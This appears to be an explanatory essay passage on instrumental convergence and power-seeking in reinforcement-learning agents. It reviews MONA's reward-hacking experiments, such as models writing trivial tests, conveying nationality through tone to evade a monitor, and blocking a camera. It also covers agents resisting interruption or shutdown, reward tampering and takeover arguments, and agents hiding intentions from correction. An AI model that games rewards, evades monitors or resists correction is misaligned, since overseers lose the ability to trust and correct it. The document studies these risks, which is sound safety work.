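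Computing power is an imperfect measure of how much each stage shapes the model. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares the stages by information instead. Late in pretraining, each token still gives the model about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail result gives at most 1 bit for a whole episode, and only when the model succeeds half the time. With 10,000 tokens per episode, that maximum is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. With a million tokens, it is three million times less.

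These are upper limits, and a few bits can matter a lot. Ord notes that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the internet's text has little value. A pretrained model can also imitate a huge range of characters, and choosing one out of a million takes only 20 bits.

### Training each step by itself

To find out what a long horizon contributes, one has to change the horizon and leave the rewards alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, did this in experiments at Google DeepMind on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

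r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the consequences, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to ask for the server log, but only because the overseer expects the log to help.

In one of the MONA paper's three environments, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The model is rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they cover the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. When trained with MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

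In another environment, the model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. With MONA, the model scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

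The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to instrumental convergence. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward even though it earns nothing directly. Heath (2026) reanalysed the data from the runs Farquhar and colleagues released and confirmed, in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, that the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. The MONA agent did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the ordinary agent.

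This is good evidence that crediting actions with later rewards can produce such behaviour, because both methods used the same rewards. Lengthening the horizon in Camera Dropbox also made blocking the camera more likely. But Farquhar and colleagues designed the environments to contain a profitable hack, and the two that use language models have only two steps each. They also told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. In one run of the loan experiment, they rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake and the model still hid nationality, so evading the monitor can't be the whole reason it did this.

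MONA limits performance because an agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they expect people to be able to detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. MONA also depends on having a good enough overseer. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with one that had learned from examples. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training. That is plausible, since Heath's pilot runs had at most 3,072 steps and the original runs had about a million.

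The overseer must also judge actions without looking at their results. When Farquhar and colleagues scored the rewritten loan applications by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the applications again contained hidden information about nationality. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that looks up the expected answers to the tests.

### Measuring instrumental behaviour during training

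In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues introduced the InstrumentalEval benchmark to compare models trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning. Finished models usually also differ in size, data and safety training, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a gap in their scores. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson avoided much of this problem in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) by applying the benchmark to 16 saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think.

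The benchmark has 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking computers, making copies of oneself and various kinds of deception. In one, the model manages a team that has fallen behind and has to report to a boss who may replace it. The model could hide the delay. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour.

| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
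|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise that Alparslan and colleagues describe happened before this reinforcement learning began, while the model was learning from pairs of better and worse answers. The peak at step 200 may be partly chance, because the saved versions on either side of it scored 34% and 38%. There is stronger evidence for the later decline they describe. Between the first row of the table and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental responses in 13 scenarios and started giving them in 3. The rate for a larger model of the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

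The figures have several limitations. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at step 200, and on 69% on average. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per scenario. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so later versions may have run out of tokens more often before proposing anything. The responses also describe what the model would do in an imagined situation, where it had no actual power to gain.

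The biggest limitation for the question of long horizons is that the training used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Alparslan and colleagues point out that these tasks give a model little direct reason to acquire resources or protect itself. Their results count against the idea that any reinforcement learning on outcomes makes a model more inclined to seek power, but the study didn't test training on long tasks in which access and resources help.

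### How much of the predictor is left?

One reading of this evidence is that reinforcement learning will gradually reduce the predictor's indifference to consequences. The effect should be stronger when reinforcement learning makes up more of the training and the tasks are longer. General problem-solving tasks should also strengthen it, because the skill of working out what would help achieve a goal carries over to new situations. On this view, current models behave fairly mildly because pretraining came first and taught them much more, and because a helpful character seldom conflicts with solving a mathematics problem. Those conditions may not last, because developers have strong commercial reasons to train on longer tasks.

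The other reading is that pretraining still accounts for most of what models do, and later training mainly selects among behaviors they already learned. Alparslan and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Models can also learn to persist at long tasks without a reward. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned by imitating recorded runs at a computer terminal. The agent with the longest training horizon was better at recovering from setbacks, but it also kept correcting work that was already good enough. On one simple task, it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 5 of 8 for an agent with half the horizon, and its runs were nearly twice as long.

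A model may also be able to do long tasks well without having long-term goals. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah agreed that training could easily teach models to deceive. But if episodes last a week, he expects a deceptive model to seek a high score at the end of the week, and that goal wouldn't come close to making it worthwhile to take over the world. He thinks such a model could develop longer-term goals, but he doesn't expect it by default.

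Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that long-term goals might not give an AI system much of an advantage. They reasoned that the distant future is hard to predict with any amount of computing power, so people assisted by systems with short-term goals could compete with a system that has long-term ones. One reply is that a system can have a long-term goal without being exceptionally good at pursuing it. Language models already contain a lot of information about how events unfold over years, although they learned it by predicting one token at a time, and a little more training might lead them to use it in pursuit of a distant goal. Kim and colleagues' finding that skills carry over to longer tasks makes this more plausible, but they measured success at puzzles and web navigation, not how far ahead the models' goals extend.

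So the disagreement is largely about whether goals extend beyond the episode as skills do. Training on week-long tasks doesn't reward anything that happens after the week ends. A model that wants to finish this week's task and one that wants to get as much done as possible over the next ten years could earn the same reward, as long as the second spends the week on the task. If the second used some of the week to prepare for later years, its score would usually fall and training would discourage the preparation. But if it understood this, it could wait until after training to prepare, and its reward would not distinguish it from the first model.

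## How well would an agent that learns from an unending stream of experience fit the theorems?

An agent that never stops learning has no post-training period to wait for. It also has no episode boundary after which rewards stop counting, so preparing for next year can still be valuable. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose building such agents and expect them to surpass people in many fields.

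### The proposal

Their argument starts from a shortage of human data. Most of the text good enough to improve a strong model has already gone into training or soon will, and human text doesn't contain discoveries that people haven't yet made. A program that acts and observes the results can produce new data. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

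Today's language models mostly deal with one request and carry little over to the next. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would act and learn in a single stream of experience for months or years. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and activity over many months, and a science agent could work towards a new material. A step might bring no immediate benefit, or even do short-term harm, and still be worth taking for what it leads to, as when the robot stopped cleaning to recharge.

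The agent's rewards would come from the environment. At present, an expert often judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, because an agent can't discover a strategy whose value the judge fails to see. For a cake recipe, they would rather ask someone who ate the cake than have an expert grade the recipe. They also list heart rate, exam results, profit, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels as possible signals. The agent could also learn a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions and the resulting reward, and use it to plan.

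Users would still set the goal. In the scheme that Silver and Sutton sketch, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and these reports are used to adjust the network, so a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning.

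Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent pursuing long-term goals on its own gives people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make it harder to interpret. They also expect some safety benefits. The agent could notice that its behaviour upsets people and change it. Users could correct a bad reward function, for example before a paperclip maker consumes all the Earth's resources, though Silver and Sutton add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may slow down AI systems that improve themselves.

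### What exists by late 2026

Both authors have since started companies. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and later hired four of his former DeepMind colleagues. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply computing power for what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes a system with no pretraining or human data. Silver plans to place agents inside simulations, as *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* reports, but he has said little about what the simulations will contain.

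In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. Sutton and his cofounder Khurram Javed want to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, outlines a design in which every component learns continually. The agent sets itself subtasks, learns how to solve them, and plans with models of the solutions.

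The published experiments are much more modest. *Forager* (Tang, 2026) describes a small test environment in which agents gradually lose their ability to learn. Known remedies help, but having the agent build a better summary of what it has seen helps more. Current methods still fall short when the supply of new tasks is endless. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) turns the online game Agar.io into a benchmark for agents that should keep learning and never settle on a fixed policy. A continuing agent with general abilities is still only planned, so any comparison with the theorems has to be based on its intended design.

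### Comparing the three kinds of system

| Assumption | Pretrained predictor | Language model trained on episodes | Continuing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite states | Yes, for texts of limited length | Yes in principle, for work on a computer | Doubtful, and its surroundings never exactly repeat |
| Full observability | Yes, if the state is the text so far | Partly; it sees the output of its commands but not the whole computer | No; it has only its sensors and messages |
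| Reward on states | No; the score depends on the predicted probabilities | Mostly, if a test checks the outcome | Mostly, if the reward comes from measurements |
| Fixed reward function | Yes | Within a task, but not between tasks | No; users keep adjusting it |
| Far-sightedness | No; predictions don't affect later text | Up to the end of the episode | Yes, if designers choose a long horizon |
| Shutdown as a terminal state | No counterpart | It ends the episode, but another one begins | Yes, if it is permanent |
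| Suitable symmetry | Trivial, with no states to choose between | Approximate at best | Approximate at best |
| Optimality | Not exactly | No | No, and its policy keeps changing |

The continuing agent fits the theorems best on far-sightedness, but an unending stream of experience doesn't by itself imply a long horizon. An agent could learn without a break for years and discount future rewards so steeply that only the next ten seconds matter. If it acts once a second, a horizon of 30 days requires a γ of about 0.9999996. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* gives examples that need horizons of that kind, such as a fitness plan that takes months to produce results.

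The rewards also fit the theorems more closely. Rewards computed from measurements, such as a student's exam result, resemble the goals over observations in Turner's pixel example, where convergence was strongest. The exam result depends on what the student has learned, whichever words the tutor used. But the proposed reward network can also take the agent's own actions as input, and the resemblance weakens if it rewards particular actions for their own sake.

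The case for building such agents suggests that they won't meet the theorems' assumptions of finiteness and full observability. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital summarizes it, holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. Such an agent can't know the full state of the world. The average-reward theorems also compare the long-run shares of time spent in different states, which mean little if no state ever recurs. Grouping similar situations into one state would make the shares meaningful again, but would probably break the exact symmetries. Silver's simulations might fit the theorems better, since a computer program has a finite number of states and its designers could reveal all of them to the agent.

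The changing reward function is harder to assess. Silver and Sutton note that one can treat the user's feedback as a single overall reward, and the adjustable network as only a means of maximizing it. On that view the reward function is fixed and rewards the feedback itself, so the agent has a reason to influence what the user reports. If the agent instead judges every future by its present reward function, it has a reason to prevent the user from changing that function, which is one of Omohundro's original drives. The theorems cover neither case directly. An adjustable reward removes both incentives only if the agent ignores its own influence on the adjustments when it plans.

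### What is being off worth?

The theorems treat "off" as a state with a reward of its own, drawn in the same way as all the others. That is why it was optimal for 10% of reward functions in the example with nine other places to stay and a γ approaching 1. But a machine that is off collects no rewards. If being off always counts as 0, the answer depends on where zero lies among the other rewards:

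| Range of the nine other rewards | Off is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0% |
| −1 to 1 | 0.2% |
| −9 to 1 | 39% |
| −1 to 0 | 100% |

"Off" is best only if all nine rewards are negative. With rewards spread evenly from −1 to 1, the chance of that is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. With rewards spread evenly from −9 to 1, the chance is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The swapping argument behind the theorems no longer works, because it relies on giving "off" the reward of some other state.

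In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a related result for idealized agents, including AIXI. They define death as the point after which an agent no longer observes or acts. When the probabilities that AIXI's models assign to the possible next observations add up to less than 1, Martin et al. interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent in effect assigns a 3% probability to dying at that step. An agent that maximizes reward then behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, although death is not an explicit part of its design.

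Suppose the agent knows its environment and always has some action whose value isn't zero. Martin and colleagues proved that if its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward in a continuing task normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can, because the reward after death stays at 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that earns 0.6 per step expects a return of 6 from staying on and 0 from dying. Subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the return from staying on to −4, so the agent would prefer to die. If designers had treated death as an ordinary state whose reward also fell by 1, the return from dying would be −10 and the agent would still prefer to stay on.

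Whether the agents that Silver and Sutton propose would seek or avoid shutdown could depend on a minor design choice. A medical assistant might receive a patient's pain score as a penalty, so that a pain of 4 out of 10 gives a reward of −4. It might instead receive 10 minus the score, which gives a reward of 6. Both versions rank treatments the same way as long as the agent stays on. But if the agent treats being off as a reward of 0, it has a reason to seek shutdown in the first version and to avoid it in the second.

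Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk, and that a safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

### Does the agent learn to resist interruption?

Operators usually want to stop an agent only temporarily. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or do the more valuable work of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The robot may learn to stay inside, because the interruptions have made outdoor work less rewarding. An agent could learn to disable the stop button for the same reason.

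Whether it does so depends partly on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a score for each action in each state. After an action with reward r, each method moves that action's score towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest score among the next actions)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the score of the action that the agent actually takes next)

If an operator forces the agent's next action, Sarsa's target uses the value of that action, while Q-learning's target uses the value of the best action, as if the agent were free to choose it.

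In a small example by Orseau and Armstrong with γ = 0.5, an agent can earn 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, for a return of 1.8. It can also earn 1 per step somewhere else, for a return of 2, but an operator there sometimes forces it to leave and earn nothing for that step. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the second plan is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns to stay away from the operator, while Q-learning learns to go back after each interruption, as though no one would interrupt it again. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change to its target, which then uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

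The proofs assume a finite Markov decision process in which the agent can reach any state from any other and keeps trying every action. Permanent shutdown violates that assumption, so the result covers only temporary interruptions. The probability that the operator interrupts must also rise only gradually towards 1, because an agent that is always stopped at the same point never learns what happens after it.

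Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms, policy-search methods in particular, can be fixed so easily. The policy gradient is one such method. It counts any reward lost to an interruption against the actions that came before it, so without a correction it should behave more like Sarsa, though this is an inference from the formula rather than a theorem.

### An agent that has never been switched off

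An agent that learns purely from its own trial and error can learn from an interruption, because it resumes afterwards, but it can't learn from a permanent shutdown. Q-learning changes an action's score after the agent sees what comes next, and an agent that has been permanently shut down sees nothing more.

Developers could unintentionally supply the missing experience. Suppose they run a thousand copies of an agent and train all of them on the pooled records. If one copy is permanently shut down and its record ends in a run of zero rewards, the other copies can learn to avoid whatever preceded the shutdown. Training in episodes has the same effect, because the program that updates the model keeps running after each episode ends.

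An agent that learns only from its own history may also become overconfident. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's belief in a dangerous environment, relative to its belief in a safe version of the same environment, can only fall while it survives. Suppose an agent starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, a 1% risk of death at every step and no risk. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 27%. After 500 steps, it gives it 0.7%, even if the risk is real. Only the agent's death could show that the belief was wrong, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

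This applies only to risks the agent has taken. If it has never walked off a cliff, it learns nothing about the fall from surviving other risks, and it can go on believing the fall would kill it. So an agent might come to ignore its off switch after surviving many attempts to switch it off, while one that has always kept away from the switch might go on avoiding it.

A world model changes this, because it lets an agent apply what it learns about other things to itself. The agent could see other machines shut down when someone presses a button, or read about it. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about shutdown, whereas Ineffable's agents, with no human data, would have to learn about it some other way. Once the world model predicts that pressing the button will end the rewards, the agent can plan to prevent it the first time the situation arises, without ever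 having been shut down, just as people avoid cliffs without having fallen off one.

An agent that plans can still avoid this. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. That agent plans as though it will carry out its own choices, and treats an interruption as a temporary change in its policy instead of an event in the world. A practical world model would tend to lose this separation, because in the recorded data pressing the button reliably comes before a loss of reward. Designers would have to deliberately keep that pattern out of the agent's planning.

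### Taking control of the reward

The strongest argument for concern about such agents doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an advanced agent that has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. Suppose the agent receives more reward when sensors report less carbon dioxide in the air. It could conclude that the reward depends on the actual carbon dioxide level, as its designers intended, or on the numbers the sensors send. Both explanations fit everything it has seen so far.

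The agent can separate them with an experiment, such as feeding clean air to a sensor. The reading falls, the reward rises and the atmosphere stays the same. From then on, the second explanation fits better. No observation could ever refute it, because the agent only learns about its reward through the signal. The argument depends on the following premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. A person would think of both explanations, so the agent will too.
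2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs an experiment when the information is worth more than the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation that its designers intended.
4. The experiment is cheap. This is plausible for a sensor that nobody is watching, but less so if operators look for tampering and respond to it.
5. With enough kinds of action available, some way of taking control of the reward probably exists. As Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out, this fails for a simple system with few possible actions, but access to the internet opens up many more.
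6. The agent can probably defeat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all. This depends heavily on how capable the agent is.

Once the agent controls its reward signal, the main threat to its future reward is that someone will take back control. More computers, energy and defences would each make that slightly less likely, much as further checks kept raising expected utility for Bostrom's paperclip maker. In a plain-language account in The Decoder, two of the paper's authors concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

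This avoids the main weakness of counting reward functions. Designers may choose a reward carefully rather than at random, but that doesn't help if the agent pursues the signal that delivers the reward. However, each premise is a judgement about what advanced agents are likely to be like. The third seems the most open to dispute, since designers might find a way to build in the right bias. Cohen tried something similar with the penalty on memory in his boxed agent. The argument is also about agents that plan towards reward, and Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* raises the objection that trained systems may not have reward as their target at all.

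Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including myopia and imitation learning, and explain their concerns about each. Pretrained predictors rely on imitation, and training in episodes keeps agents somewhat myopic, but Silver and Sutton want to move beyond both.

In 2024 Cohen and four co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, based a policy proposal on this argument in an article in *Science*. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a goal better over a long horizon. They argue that testing can't establish that a sufficiently capable one is safe. If the agent recognizes the test, it can behave well until the test is over. A test it doesn't recognize is dangerous if it gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control. They therefore propose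 that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to make them. A successful continuing agent of the kind that Silver and Sutton describe would almost certainly meet their definition of a long-term planning agent.

### Byrnes's critique

In April 2025 Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, published a reply to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. He agrees that agents of this kind are coming and that they probably need long-term goals. But he argues that nobody knows how to write a reward function that wouldn't lead to disaster in a superintelligent agent, and that Silver and Sutton's proposal doesn't change this.

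Byrnes's main objection concerns the adjustable reward. Suppose the network can combine a hundred signals, such as body mass index, company profits and "likes" on Facebook. He calls this set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If a powerful agent would do something terrible whichever one it maximized, a clever way of choosing among the combinations doesn't help. An agent told to improve someone's fitness, for example, might do best by forcing that person to exercise forever.

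Silver and Sutton would presumably answer that users can correct the reward as soon as they see a problem. Byrnes accepts that this works for now, since developers already fix misbehaving agents by adjusting the reward or the environment and retraining. He expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as one more obstacle to plan around, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. The agent might then hide its intentions until nobody could correct it. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has the same incentive. Byrnes doesn't prove that every combination of signals is dangerous, but Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on the agent leaving the means of correction alone, and they give no reason why a capable planner would.

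He also sees less reason to expect kindness from these agents than from language models, which pick up much of their behaviour by imitating people. An agent that learns from rewards can observe that people help each other and treat this only as a fact about human behaviour. Leaving out human data altogether, as Ineffable plans to do, would remove that source of decent behaviour, along with the scheming characters that a predictor can imitate.

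Byrnes contrasts the proposal with Google DeepMind's MONA. Silver and Sutton want agents to find effective long-term plans that people don't understand, and MONA is designed to prevent this. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting, and thinks a safe reward function for far-sighted agents probably exists, although nobody has found it.

Some replies to his post were more hopeful. One commenter suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway before agents could become extremely capable, which would give them tools for alignment. But another expected the fixes to work in every case developers test and then fail in more extreme ones.

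A longer exchange addressed whether agents come to want the reward signal itself, which bears on Cohen's third premise. Byrnes argued that they normally come to value the noticeable things that precede a reward. An agent that earns reward whenever someone presses a red button may want the button pressed without wanting to short the wire behind it, just as many people who understand how an addictive drug works don't want to take it. The commenter thought this was too fragile to rely on, because a slightly smarter agent might shift its attention from the button to the wire. Even if the third premise is false, the danger could remain, since an agent that cares only about the button still has a reason to seize control of it.

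Byrnes also pointed out that an agent that learns continually gets feedback on every unfamiliar action as soon as it has taken it. This is an advantage over a model that stops learning before release. But the feedback comes too late to help with irreversible actions, such as the agent copying itself to computers outside its developers' control.

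## Does it matter that real agents are never optimal?

The agents in the theorems always follow the best available policy, which no trained system does in a complex environment. Even chess programs that beat every human lose games to newer versions, and chess is far simpler than running a company's computers. In their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues conceded that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when they are superhuman. They still expected their main conclusions to apply, because researchers keep pushing learned policies towards the optimum, but they had no proof.

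The gap matters because an agent that is only close to optimal may take either of two options that are nearly equally good.

Turner later criticized his own result for a different reason. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the essay practically irrelevant to alignment and warned that it might harm readers' intuitions. He recommended reading his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* instead, where he argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that aim at reward. If he is right, results about what most reward functions favour may describe a kind of agent that nobody is building.

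The objection combines three claims:

1. Agents fall short of the optimum, because they make mistakes or don't know all their options.
2. Agents don't aim at reward, even when they earn a lot of it.
3. Agents are incoherent, so no single goal explains what they do.

These claims need separate answers because a player's skill doesn't determine what the player is aiming for. A weak chess player misses the best moves but still consistently aims to win, while a brilliant player who cares only about beautiful combinations may win often without aiming to.

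### How much difference does a small shortfall make?

In the average-reward example with "off" and nine other places to stay, an optimal agent switches off for 10% of reward draws. Suppose we know only that the agent's average reward is within ε (epsilon) of the best possible. If the best of the nine places beats "off" by more than ε, the agent must stay on. If "off" beats all nine by more than ε, it must switch off. Otherwise, it may do either. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probabilities are

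P(must stay on) = 1 − ε − (1 − ε¹⁰)/10

P(must switch off) = (1 − ε)¹⁰/10

| ε | Must stay on | Must switch off | May do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 89% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.3% | 39.7% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.01% | 60% |

A shortfall of 0.1 is substantial, since the best of the ten places gives an average reward of 0.91. Yet in 80% of draws, every policy within that margin stays on. A margin of 0.5 hardly restricts the agent, because even choosing a place at random falls short of the best by only 0.41 on average.

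The table covers deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same state. Randomizing gives the agent more options. If the best place gives a reward of 0.9 and "off" gives 0.4, the agent can switch off a fifth of the time and lose only 0.1 on average.

The outcome in the undecided cases depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes. If it chooses at random among all the places within 0.1 of the best, it switches off for exactly 10% of draws, just as an optimal agent does, because the random choice favors none of the ten places. If it chooses "off" whenever "off" is within 0.1 of the best, perhaps because it is the easiest place to reach, it switches off for 20% of draws. If it chooses "off" only when no other place is within 0.1 of the best, the figure is 3.5%. However large the mistakes are, they can weaken or strengthen the tendency to stay on only if they favor some options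 over others.

These figures depend on the spread of the rewards. Turner has written that he could extend his theorems to nearly optimal policies, but that the margin might have to be extremely small. One obstacle is that the theorems cover every orbit, including those in which all the rewards lie within 0.1 of one another. In those orbits, an agent with a margin of 0.1 could settle anywhere.

### Options that an agent can't find

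Real agents often make lopsided mistakes because some options are much harder to discover than others. Turner and colleagues illustrate this in the appendix where they propose a version of POWER for agents that aren't optimal. Their agent has 10^(10^10) actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the starting state, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, two of the actions each lead to a different final state, and all the rest lead to a third.

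The right side has more final states, so it gives an optimal agent more POWER. But an agent that learns by trying actions will soon find both final states on the left and only one on the right, because it has practically no chance of finding either of the two rare actions.

With uniform rewards and an agent that maximizes average reward, the modified measure gives these values:

| What the agent knows | POWER on the left | POWER on the right | POWER at the start |
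|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Everything | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 |

The agent in the middle row gains power by going left, into the smaller region, and it is right to do so. Someone applying the original definition would expect a power-seeking agent to go the other way.

This supports the objection, because an imperfect agent may do the opposite of what the theorems suggest. But it also means the agent's preference can reverse as it learns, so a better explorer may take a route to greater control that a weak agent ignores.

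### Redirecting a decision-maker

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that takes parameters, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever its parameters make it favour A, rearranging them can make it favour B.

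Their simplest example is a Pac-Man player with three possible outcomes: dying to a nearby ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Cherry |
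| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Death |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry |

A player who picks the best outcome dies in two of the six rows. As in the 2021 proofs, swapping utilities turns each of those rows into others where the player survives. Here each one yields two such rows, so survival is twice as common as death.

The general theorem uses the same counting. Let θ stand for the parameters. Suppose that for every θ that makes the procedure favour A, there are n rearrangements that make it favour B, and that no two of these rearrangements, from the same θ or from different ones, give the same result. Then in every orbit,

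(number of θ that favour B) ≥ n × (number of θ that favour A)

This settles how the majority grows when an environment has many symmetries, a question the 2021 paper left open. It also doesn't require the agent to be optimal or to see the whole state of the world.

But the condition is so easy to meet that meeting it is little evidence of agency. A player who always picks the worst outcome also dies in only two of the six rows. A player who ignores the utilities and picks at random survives with probability two thirds in every row, so it meets the condition trivially. Another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, which takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1, meets it too. Among their examples, only a "stubborn" player who always picks death fails the condition.

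The random player tends to survive because two of the three outcomes involve surviving, not because it seeks power in the sense that worries people. The theorem shows that a tendency towards larger sets of outcomes doesn't require optimality, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that plans to stay alive from one that chooses at random.

The random player does need the ability to bring about the outcome it has picked. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. That ability separates weak learners from strong ones in their main example, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

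### Getting out of the first room

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys and other items. Rewards are rare, which makes the game hard for learning algorithms. Suppose that the reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more final screens, because more rooms, items and scores are possible. A perfect planner would therefore leave the room under most reward functions.

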